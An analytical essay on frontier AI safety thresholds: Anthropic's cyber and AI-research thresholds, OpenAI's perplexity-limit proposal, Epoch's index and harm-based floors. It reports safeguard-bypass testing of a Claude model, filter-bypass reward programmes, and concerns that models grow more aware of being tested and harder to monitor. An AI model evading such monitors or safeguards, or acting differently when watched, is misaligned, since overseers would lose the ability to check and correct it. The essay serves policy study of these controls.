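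#### Cyber safeguards without a threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, applies the company's existing policy to its models. Anthropic published no new policy that month and did not add a cyber threshold. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that offensive cyber drives more of the changes in the report than anything else but has no chapter or rating there.

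The company still restricts cyber use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers of access it grants to verified security professionals. Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten simulated operations five times. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the tier for defenders, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. At the tier for authorised attackers (red teams), they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

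These safeguards seem to accomplish a lot. Outsiders can see what they block today, but not which future ability would require Anthropic to tighten them.

#### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the hardest of the three companies' to apply, because half of it concerns a rate of progress. "Double the rate" means making two years' expected progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, for a combined annual gain of 9×. Two years at that rate give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 81× in one year. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive might still fall far short of that.

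The doubling must also be likely to lead to further acceleration. Suppose AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but a chip shortage kept the overall pace steady. The July revision clarifies that Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document dated the day before, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Anthropic may have met the threshold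 even earlier. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what they call an "early warning threshold".

Unlike in Karnofsky's if-then rule, a company rather than a model has crossed the line, so there is no obvious product to hold back. Anthropic plans more security research, closer monitoring of its own staff and AI systems, and systematic alignment tests. It must also obtain an outside review whenever it heavily redacts a Risk Report that covers such capable models. Its policy recommends much more for the whole industry, including security at roughly the fourth of five levels devised by the research organisation RAND, which would resist most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic does not promise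 to meet the recommended standard alone, but it would delay its own development to do so if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or that all such competitors had already made a strong case for their safety.

### One model's path through a framework

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a company applies these rules to a particular model. Anthropic first has to decide whether a model needs a new analysis. Its current policy requires one when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Its 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements.

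Some tests are automated, which makes them easy to repeat on each new model. Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2, first reported in May with an earlier model, has the model design RNA sequences. In other tests, experts and non-experts work with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the determination rested mostly on these tests with people, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and judging how reliable its own advice was. That may be the right evidence for a threshold about replacing a rare specialist, but it is slow to gather and hard for others to repeat.

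Anthropic reported the results in a system card, the public document that accompanies a model. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

People inside the company make the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves deployments based on the risk assessments. For the Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, that officer and the chief executive make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

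A CB-1 verdict calls for the protections that Anthropic labels ASL-3. These include classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against model theft. Anthropic already had these in place, so it released the companion model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A CB-2 verdict would have required protections at least this strong over a wider range of uses.

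The policy continues to apply after release, since the next Risk Report has to cover every publicly deployed model and disclose noteworthy lapses in its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the classifiers required by the threshold had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company also raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons.

### The safety margin

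If a threshold triggers only when a model is already dangerous, the developer has to build safeguards after the dangerous model exists. The threshold therefore has to be set at a lower capability level, and how much lower depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose, which are test results that show a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level before it gets there.

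Suppose that models' ability doubles every four months and safeguards take six months to build. Ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time, so the threshold that triggers the work must be about 2.8 times lower than the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, work on the safeguards has to begin when models can complete tasks that take about 14 hours.

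That assumes the developer notices at once. If it tests only every three months, a model may pass the alarm just after one round and go undetected until the next. The developer then needs nine months' warning, which raises the margin to 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, and lowers the alarm to a little over 8 hours.

Six months is a reasonable allowance, since even one measure can take longer to prepare. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical filters that would match or beat all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, ahead of schedule, after about seven and a half months. Better internal testing of this kind is one of the measures planned for the AI research threshold, which the company declared met about a month later.

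Anthropic's first policy fixed the margin at 6× in effective compute. At the 9× yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, that margin lasts almost ten months. If AI starts to speed up AI research and growth reaches 81× a year, it lasts less than five months, which is too short for a six-month project. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities.

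A wide margin also brings back some of the cost that the if-then rule was meant to avoid. In the four-month example, the developer starts paying for safeguards six months before any model needs them, and it may pay for much longer if progress slows. The sceptical executive may not agree to act at a third of the dangerous level, despite having agreed to act at the level itself.

The calculation works only for abilities that testers can measure on a scale with meaningful ratios, such as the length of a task. Nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be 2.8 times short of replacing a world-leading weapons scientist. For abilities like that, testers can look for easier skills that a model would probably acquire first, or they can forecast. Anthropic chose forecasting for its AI research threshold by including "observe or expect" in the definition, and in November it relied on a forecast.

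## The case for limits shared by all developers

A company's own threshold restrains only that company. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models, and one withdraws its model because its safeguards against hacking aren't ready. Its customers, including any attackers, can move to the other three. The company loses revenue, but the number of attacks may hardly change. Supporters of shared limits conclude that every developer should have the same levels and that outsiders should be able to check them.

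The companies accept much of this. As Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its pause in training two months earlier had come at "a real competitive cost". It added that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards.

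The argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with an attack needs only one model that provides it, so one developer's refusal does little to stop them. When the risk is that a company will lose control of its own system, a company that holds back removes one source of danger, at least until a rival builds something similar.

Outside checks matter because two companies can make much the same commitment but apply it with private tests of very different difficulty. The company with the easier test releases its model sooner, which puts pressure on the other to relax its standards. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a common minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it, with any company free to be stricter. They cite a METR survey of twelve published safety policies that shows an uneven starting point, with nine policies having capability thresholds and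 eight setting conditions for halting development.

The idea of a shared limit is older than most of these policies. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, and that an international authority should inspect projects above some threshold. It didn't specify a unit for measuring that growth.

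### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Three and a half years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models using log-perplexity as the unit, meaning the average error in predicting the next token of text that they have kept out of training. He made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026.

To compute log-perplexity, a tester runs the model through the text and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, the errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.80. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.2 options.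 A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores from GPT-3.5 onwards. The third column of this table converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the correct token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
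| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that solved open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" mathematical results |
| The next window | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

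Small differences in score add up over a text. The difference between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over a passage of 100 tokens, so the later model gives the whole passage a probability about 3 million (e^15) times as high.

Pachocki prefers log-perplexity to benchmarks because it measures the base model, and he expects it to remain informative for longer. Developers first train a base model to predict a very large body of text, and this "pretraining" creates most of the model's potential abilities. They then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out particular abilities, which benchmarks test. Benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely stopped being informative by GPT-4.

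Pachocki also wants a measure that works no matter how much of the research is done by AI. In mathematics, OpenAI's models went from failing at open problems to solving one after another rather suddenly. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. If a model discovered a much more efficient way to train its successor, the improvement would show up as lower log-perplexity, but a limit on computing power would not detect it.

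#### The first limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In the 0.68–0.70 window, he expects current auditing methods to work less well and models to become more aware of being tested or trained. He named no value for the limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

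This is still an if-then rule, but its condition doesn't mention any danger. Karnofsky's example began with the ability to help a novice build a weapon, and the required safeguard followed from it. A limit at 0.70 would apply even if nobody had foreseen the dangerous ability that appeared at that level. But nobody can derive the limit's value from a danger either, so developers would have to choose it mostly by looking at how quickly models have changed so far.

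Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November in a company blog post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They recommended setting the thresholds using perplexity, which they called "our closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations. They said the condition for passing the first threshold should concern "monitorability", or how well people can monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes this condition as a test of whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

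The limit relative to people goes further than Pachocki's proposal. Altman and Brockman would apply it even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. Perplexity isn't much use for that decision because no point on its scale corresponds to human intelligence, so the step from 0.76 to 0.70 is progress but doesn't measure how far ahead of people a model is.

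### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers train on different data and use different test sets, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of any text is unpredictable.

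Advances outside pretraining are a serious problem for a limit based on perplexity. Reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable, as Pachocki says, but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived between the two releases. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have registered almost none of that progress.

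OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. This is sensible, but another evaluation must then measure the gains from later training, and developers would need to agree on a limit for that one too. A perplexity limit alone would also change what companies work on. A company close to the limit could stop improving its base model and shift that computing power to reinforcement learning, and its products would keep improving while its perplexity score stayed the same.

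Pachocki could reply that the base model determines how much capability can be drawn out of it. Log-perplexity would then measure potential, somewhat like the "latent" ability that Morris and colleagues wanted their levels to count. A cap on potential is useful even if potential is a poor guide to today's product, because the cap restricts what anyone could later get out of the model.

#### Predicting abilities from a score

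Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting frontier AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values on the graph. Pachocki says much the same, and he sees this as a reason to stop at intervals and check which capabilities have appeared. But a developer who must give up six months of progress will want to know why the limit is 0.70 rather than 0.65, and there is no reason in the record so far.

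Mowshowitz doubts that the fall to 0.76 explains the mathematical results. OpenAI improved its later training, its tools and its computing power over the same period, and two things that improve with time will correlate even if neither causes the other. A better test would give base models with different scores the same further training and then compare them. If the model with the lower score consistently gained new abilities, Pachocki's case would be much stronger.

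A small test set can also make scores too imprecise for a fixed limit. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI and computing power, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and says OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Suppose that the errors on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented figure). With 10,000 tokens, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.03, which is wider than the whole 0.68–0.70 window. With a million tokens, it is about ±0.003. Comparing two models on the same text is more precise, since a hard passage is hard for both, but a fixed limit depends on each model's own score.

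#### The unknown floor

Log-perplexity can't fall to 0, since even a perfect predictor wouldn't know what name a programmer will give a new variable. As models approach the minimum, their scores will improve more slowly, and Pachocki expects each small gain to correspond to a larger increase in intelligence.

Successive limits are hard to space when the minimum possible error is unknown. If the minimum is 0.60, a model at 0.76 has 0.16 of avoidable error, and a fall to 0.69 removes 44% of it. If the minimum is 0.30, the same fall removes only 15%. Developers who agreed on limits at equal intervals might find the first step easy and the third much larger, and they couldn't tell in advance which step would be dangerous.

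### Comparing scores between companies

A perplexity score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 characters of English text. Company A's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, and its model has an average error of 0.80 per token. Company B's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, and its model has an average error of 1.00 per token. Both models have a total error of 200 (250 × 0.80 for A and 200 × 1.00 for B), so they predict the text equally well, although B's score looks worse.

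A rule against going below 0.90 would require A to stop but let B continue. A could also comply again by switching to longer tokens, without making its model less capable.

The usual remedy is to divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The total of 200 is in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to 289 bits, and dividing by 1,000 bytes gives about 0.29 bits per byte for both models. Taylor and McCoy propose a similar correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. With it, they found that Meta's Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters at a time.

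OpenAI's series may need this correction. GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't adjust for the change. If the newer tokenizer split the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Failing to correct for this would hide some progress, and might explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

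Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI group, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and placed it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which calls the model MAI-Base-2, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days. Microsoft had not finished the model's later training by mid-October, so the comparison between the two base models is weak evidence of how the finished products compare.

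Suleyman acknowledged that Microsoft's access to the test set was a special case, and suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte and use different test sets in future. Bits per byte can correct for differences between tokenizers, but not for the choice of text.

#### The choice of text

OpenAI's published scores are based on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this codebase because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, but he concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Similarly, a company that trains on more code today would have a model that looks more advanced than a rival's, even though the rival's might be better at biology.

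A mixture of texts would be fairer, but an average score can hide differences between them. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how well language models fit 546 separate domains. A shared limit could similarly use a separate score for each kind of text that matters, though developers would then have to agree on how to weigh the scores.

Whether to keep the test set secret is a harder problem. If companies publish it, it will end up in training data, and scores will fall because the models have already seen the test. A company trying to stay above a limit would have no reason to cause this deliberately, since it would lower the company's own score. If companies keep the test set private, outsiders have to trust the score its owner reports. An independent body could hold the text and run the test itself, but it would need access to every company's base model,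 usually before release.

### Other developers' responses

Staff at METR were mostly favourable. Ajeya Cotra was glad that OpenAI had published the scores and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure it was the right metric for slowing development but thought it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on the amount used wouldn't reflect.

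Apart from Microsoft, no major developer seems to have published comparable scores by the start of December 2026. Mowshowitz asked Google and Anthropic to publish such scores, and thought they would be useful even if they were comparable only within one company's models. PYMNTS cites researchers at Google DeepMind for the point that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This is true, because a model that predicts text well will also predict people's mistakes, but the point is about the metric and is not Google's response to OpenAI.

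Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, and he complains that it has not named a specific alternative. He concedes that securities law may have kept the company from publishing its own scores so soon after its stock market listing. Whatever the reason, a shared limit can't begin with one company and its closest partner.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A limit based on capability tests would need a way to combine their results. The research organisation Epoch AI has built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns scores on many benchmarks into a single number using a statistical method from school exams. The method assigns an ability to each model, and a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores.

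In the standard version of this method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))), where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score about 73%, one at 160 about 88%, and one at 200 about 99.8%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. When one benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

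Epoch's published scores are about 126 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Unlike perplexity, the index captures gains from later training, including in reasoning. It also needs no private text, so outsiders can test any model they can use. However, a model can't be scored until it is able to attempt the tests, whereas log-perplexity is available during pretraining, when a company could still stop the run before crossing a limit.

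The index has other weaknesses as a basis for rules. Its points are relative, so a 17-point gap does not correspond to a fixed difference in what models can do, and a single number hides uneven abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues' totals do. Developers can train for the benchmarks. Scores may also change when Epoch revises its data. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. A difference that small is harmless in research, but it could move a company across a legal limit, so a rule would have to specify the edition.

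### Common floors based on harm

Perplexity and Epoch's index both measure general ability, and neither estimates how much damage a model might do. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues try to derive common minimum thresholds, or "floors", from expected harm. They calculate the expected yearly harm from each route of attack with and without AI and add up the differences. For a given form of release, they then multiply the total by a factor *s*:

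added harm = *s* × Σ (attempts × success × damage with AI − attempts × success × damage without AI)

The multiplier *s* is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. It is lower if only approved users have access. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's parameters ("open weights"), since people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. For example, if a model adds $10 million of expected harm at *s* = 1, a hypothetical multiplier of 3 for open weights raises this to $30 million.

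An attack with several stages fails if any stage fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of five stages succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attacker succeeds 33% of the time. A moderate improvement at every stage can therefore matter more than a large improvement at one. This is a good reason to test whole attacks rather than only single stages.

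#### The floor for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues use an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. For a public model that can complete a whole simulated intrusion, they calculate that the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of full public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of added harm a year at full public access. If cybercrime without AI caused $100 billion of harm a year instead, the added harm would be about $13 billion and the required exposure about 7.5%.

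These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The total for cybercrime comes from other researchers, but Anterola and colleagues chose the division of harm among types of attacker, the attack volumes, the chances of success and the release multipliers. They describe these inputs as illustrative and say the evidence is thinnest for the multipliers. Yet a company that restricts access to its model would rely on those multipliers to claim that the remaining harm was acceptable. The paper therefore offers the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, without claiming that any current scheme meets it.

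Under the proposed floor, a model reaches the lowest level when it completes the full 32-step attack in AISI's simulated network at a rate distinguishable from zero. This criterion doesn't rely on the dollar figures. All developers would use the same harness, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed beforehand. Models do better with more tokens, so one that fails ten times at this budget might succeed at a larger one. Anterola and colleagues chose zero as the dividing line because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any other success rate would be harder to defend.

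They require the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to exceed zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the matter. However, one success always meets this requirement, since even one completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.3%. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion", which is strict but clear.

A dangerous model is more likely to appear to be below the floor if it is tested with too few attempts. If its true success rate is 5%, it has a 60% chance of failing all ten of ten attempts (0.95¹⁰). With 60 attempts, the chance that it fails them all falls to about 5%. A common rule would have to fix a high enough number of attempts, since a company that wants to stay below the floor has no reason to run more than it must.

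Anterola and colleagues add higher levels for finding software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. They separate the two because a system that can do one can't necessarily do the other. For example, one automated system found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software, which meets their standard for discovery but doesn't show that the system could carry out an intrusion.

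#### No floor yet for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula and conclude that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate. Cybercrime leaves records, including 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, but biological attacks are rare enough that every term in the formula is uncertain. If experts estimated 0.01 to 1 serious attempts a year, a 1% to 20% chance of success, and 1,000 to 10 million deaths from a success, the expected toll would range from 0.1 deaths a year to 2 million. Trials of how much AI helps novices could narrow the range for the chance of success, but not the other two ranges.

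The calculation still shows which evidence is missing. A company could set a biological threshold by judgement in the meantime, as all three leading developers do, but an auditor couldn't derive that threshold from expected harm.

#### The floor for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look at the observed speed of progress rather than at harm. Their procedure is to choose a measure of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They think a floor of this kind is already workable and can cover the wording of all three companies' thresholds.

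One possible floor is five times the normal rate of progress for three months, which is close to the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. On Epoch's index, normal progress is 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months, so the floor would require a rise of 17.5 points. A rise that large would be hard to mistake for noise, since it is slightly more than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which took about thirteen months.

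Outsiders could check such a floor without asking how much of a company's code AI writes or whether its researchers feel more productive. But they would see the acceleration only after three months, when AI would already have made fifteen months of ordinary progress. They wouldn't see it at all if the company kept its newest models to itself.

### Who would set and enforce the limits

Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders can partly verify their cyber floor now but that nobody can yet enforce it. An oversight body would need the power to demand evidence of how well a company screens its users, how often people bypass its filters and how well it protects the model from theft. California's law, for instance, can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a shared floor.

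Competing developers also need legal permission to agree on shared limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he called this legally challenging and said the US government would have to grant an antitrust exemption.

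In his November essay Amodei relied more on legislation. He would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to caps on computing power and would have a qualified agency, such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, set the thresholds. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His position is quite close to that of Altman and Brockman, who published their statement the same day. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold value, and only OpenAI has proposed what to measure.

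Anthropic's delay of its own next model shows why outside checks would matter even for a company acting in good faith. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The author accepts that the company probably did move the date, since a false statement in its prospectus would carry legal risk. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. They could observe such a date and run a perplexity test on an unreleased model.

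None of this would bind developers in other countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

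## The case for other triggers: expected harm, computing power or company size

Every rule described so far takes effect when a model reaches some standard of ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon or predicting code with few errors. Critics of capability levels would instead base duties on the harm a model is likely to do, the computing power used to train it, or the company that built it. Some also doubt that knowing a model has reached a given level helps much in predicting what happens next.

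### Limits on expected harm

Regulators care about a capability because of the harm that someone might do with it, so they could limit the harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines such limits. For instance, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points.

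Older industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries also have a middle band in which an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits.

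A limit on harm allows a company to treat different dangers consistently. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company sets its cyber threshold where a model would add $50 million of expected harm a year, and its biological threshold where a model would add $5 billion. It would tolerate a hundred times as much expected harm from biological weapons as from hacking before tightening its safeguards. It might never notice, because one threshold is about zero-days and the other is about novices in a laboratory. Estimating the harm would reveal the mismatch even without a formal limit, as Koessler and colleagues concede.

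They also point out that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, since restricted access or better defences may keep the risk low. A limit on harm would account for both, and it would let the company choose the cheapest safeguards that met it.

The risk is hard to estimate. An aviation engineer has decades of records and a machine with a known purpose, whereas nobody can list every way people might misuse a general-purpose model. A fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. If an estimate is the product of five factors and the company lowers each one by 20%, the result falls by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though no single factor has to look dishonest. Somebody also has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return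 for a model's benefits, which depends on values as much as evidence.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies still rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Companies would first define risk thresholds and use them to help set the capability thresholds. A risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to harm, connects the two.

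For example, suppose that the limit is $1 billion of added harm a year, that criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 50,000 times a year, and that each success does $1 million of damage. Each percentage point that a model adds to the success rate then adds $500 million of harm, so the model reaches the limit when it adds two points. The capability threshold would be the test result that corresponds to those two points. But the threshold should be at 20 points if the true number of attempts is 5,000, and at 0.2 points if it is 500,000. With so much uncertainty, it makes sense that Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform the decision and not determine it.

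Defenders of capability levels can accept this, since it leaves their thresholds in place and gives them a better justification. Anterola and colleagues likewise present their cyber calculation as a guide to where capability thresholds should go, not as a way to decide on releases. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates become more reliable. They consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it.

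Other critics of capability levels are even more sceptical of risk estimates. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, includes a 2024 piece arguing that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Its subtitle describes these probabilities as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Estimates of fraud or theft have more data behind them, but the objection applies strongly to estimates of the rare disasters that most concern the people who write safety frameworks.

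### Effects that depend on adoption and defences

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor also argue that no level of capability marks a turning point in AI's effects. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they write that the Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and its use changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to come more slowly.

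Before a new capability can affect the economy, companies have to build products around it, train their workers and reorganise, and laws and customs have to adjust. This took decades with electricity and computing. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with such technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute had published a month earlier. They classed electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they didn't use the word to mean unimportant.

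This argument creates a problem for any definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether a system outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large medical experiments on human subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't, and without that permission the system can't do the researcher's job, however capable it is. Definitions based on impact therefore describe the state of the world, so nobody can test in a laboratory whether a system meets them. Definitions based on benchmarks can be tested, but they encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmarks without being useful elsewhere.

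Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the capacity to solve a task correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. They note that Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which require someone to give the system access. A company can grant or withhold that access regardless of how capable the model is. On this view, no score on a capability scale marks the point at which people lose control.

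Much of this argument is persuasive as a criticism of progress scales. OpenAI's fifth level, doing the work of an organization, depends on access and adoption as well as ability. The argument is weaker against thresholds for weapons or hacking, because a criminal can start using a new model immediately, while a bank may need years to reorganize around it.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept this distinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, they say their argument about misuse relies on the balance between attackers and defenders and on society's ability to become more resilient, and never relied on slow adoption. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so a government can reduce the danger by giving defenders early access.

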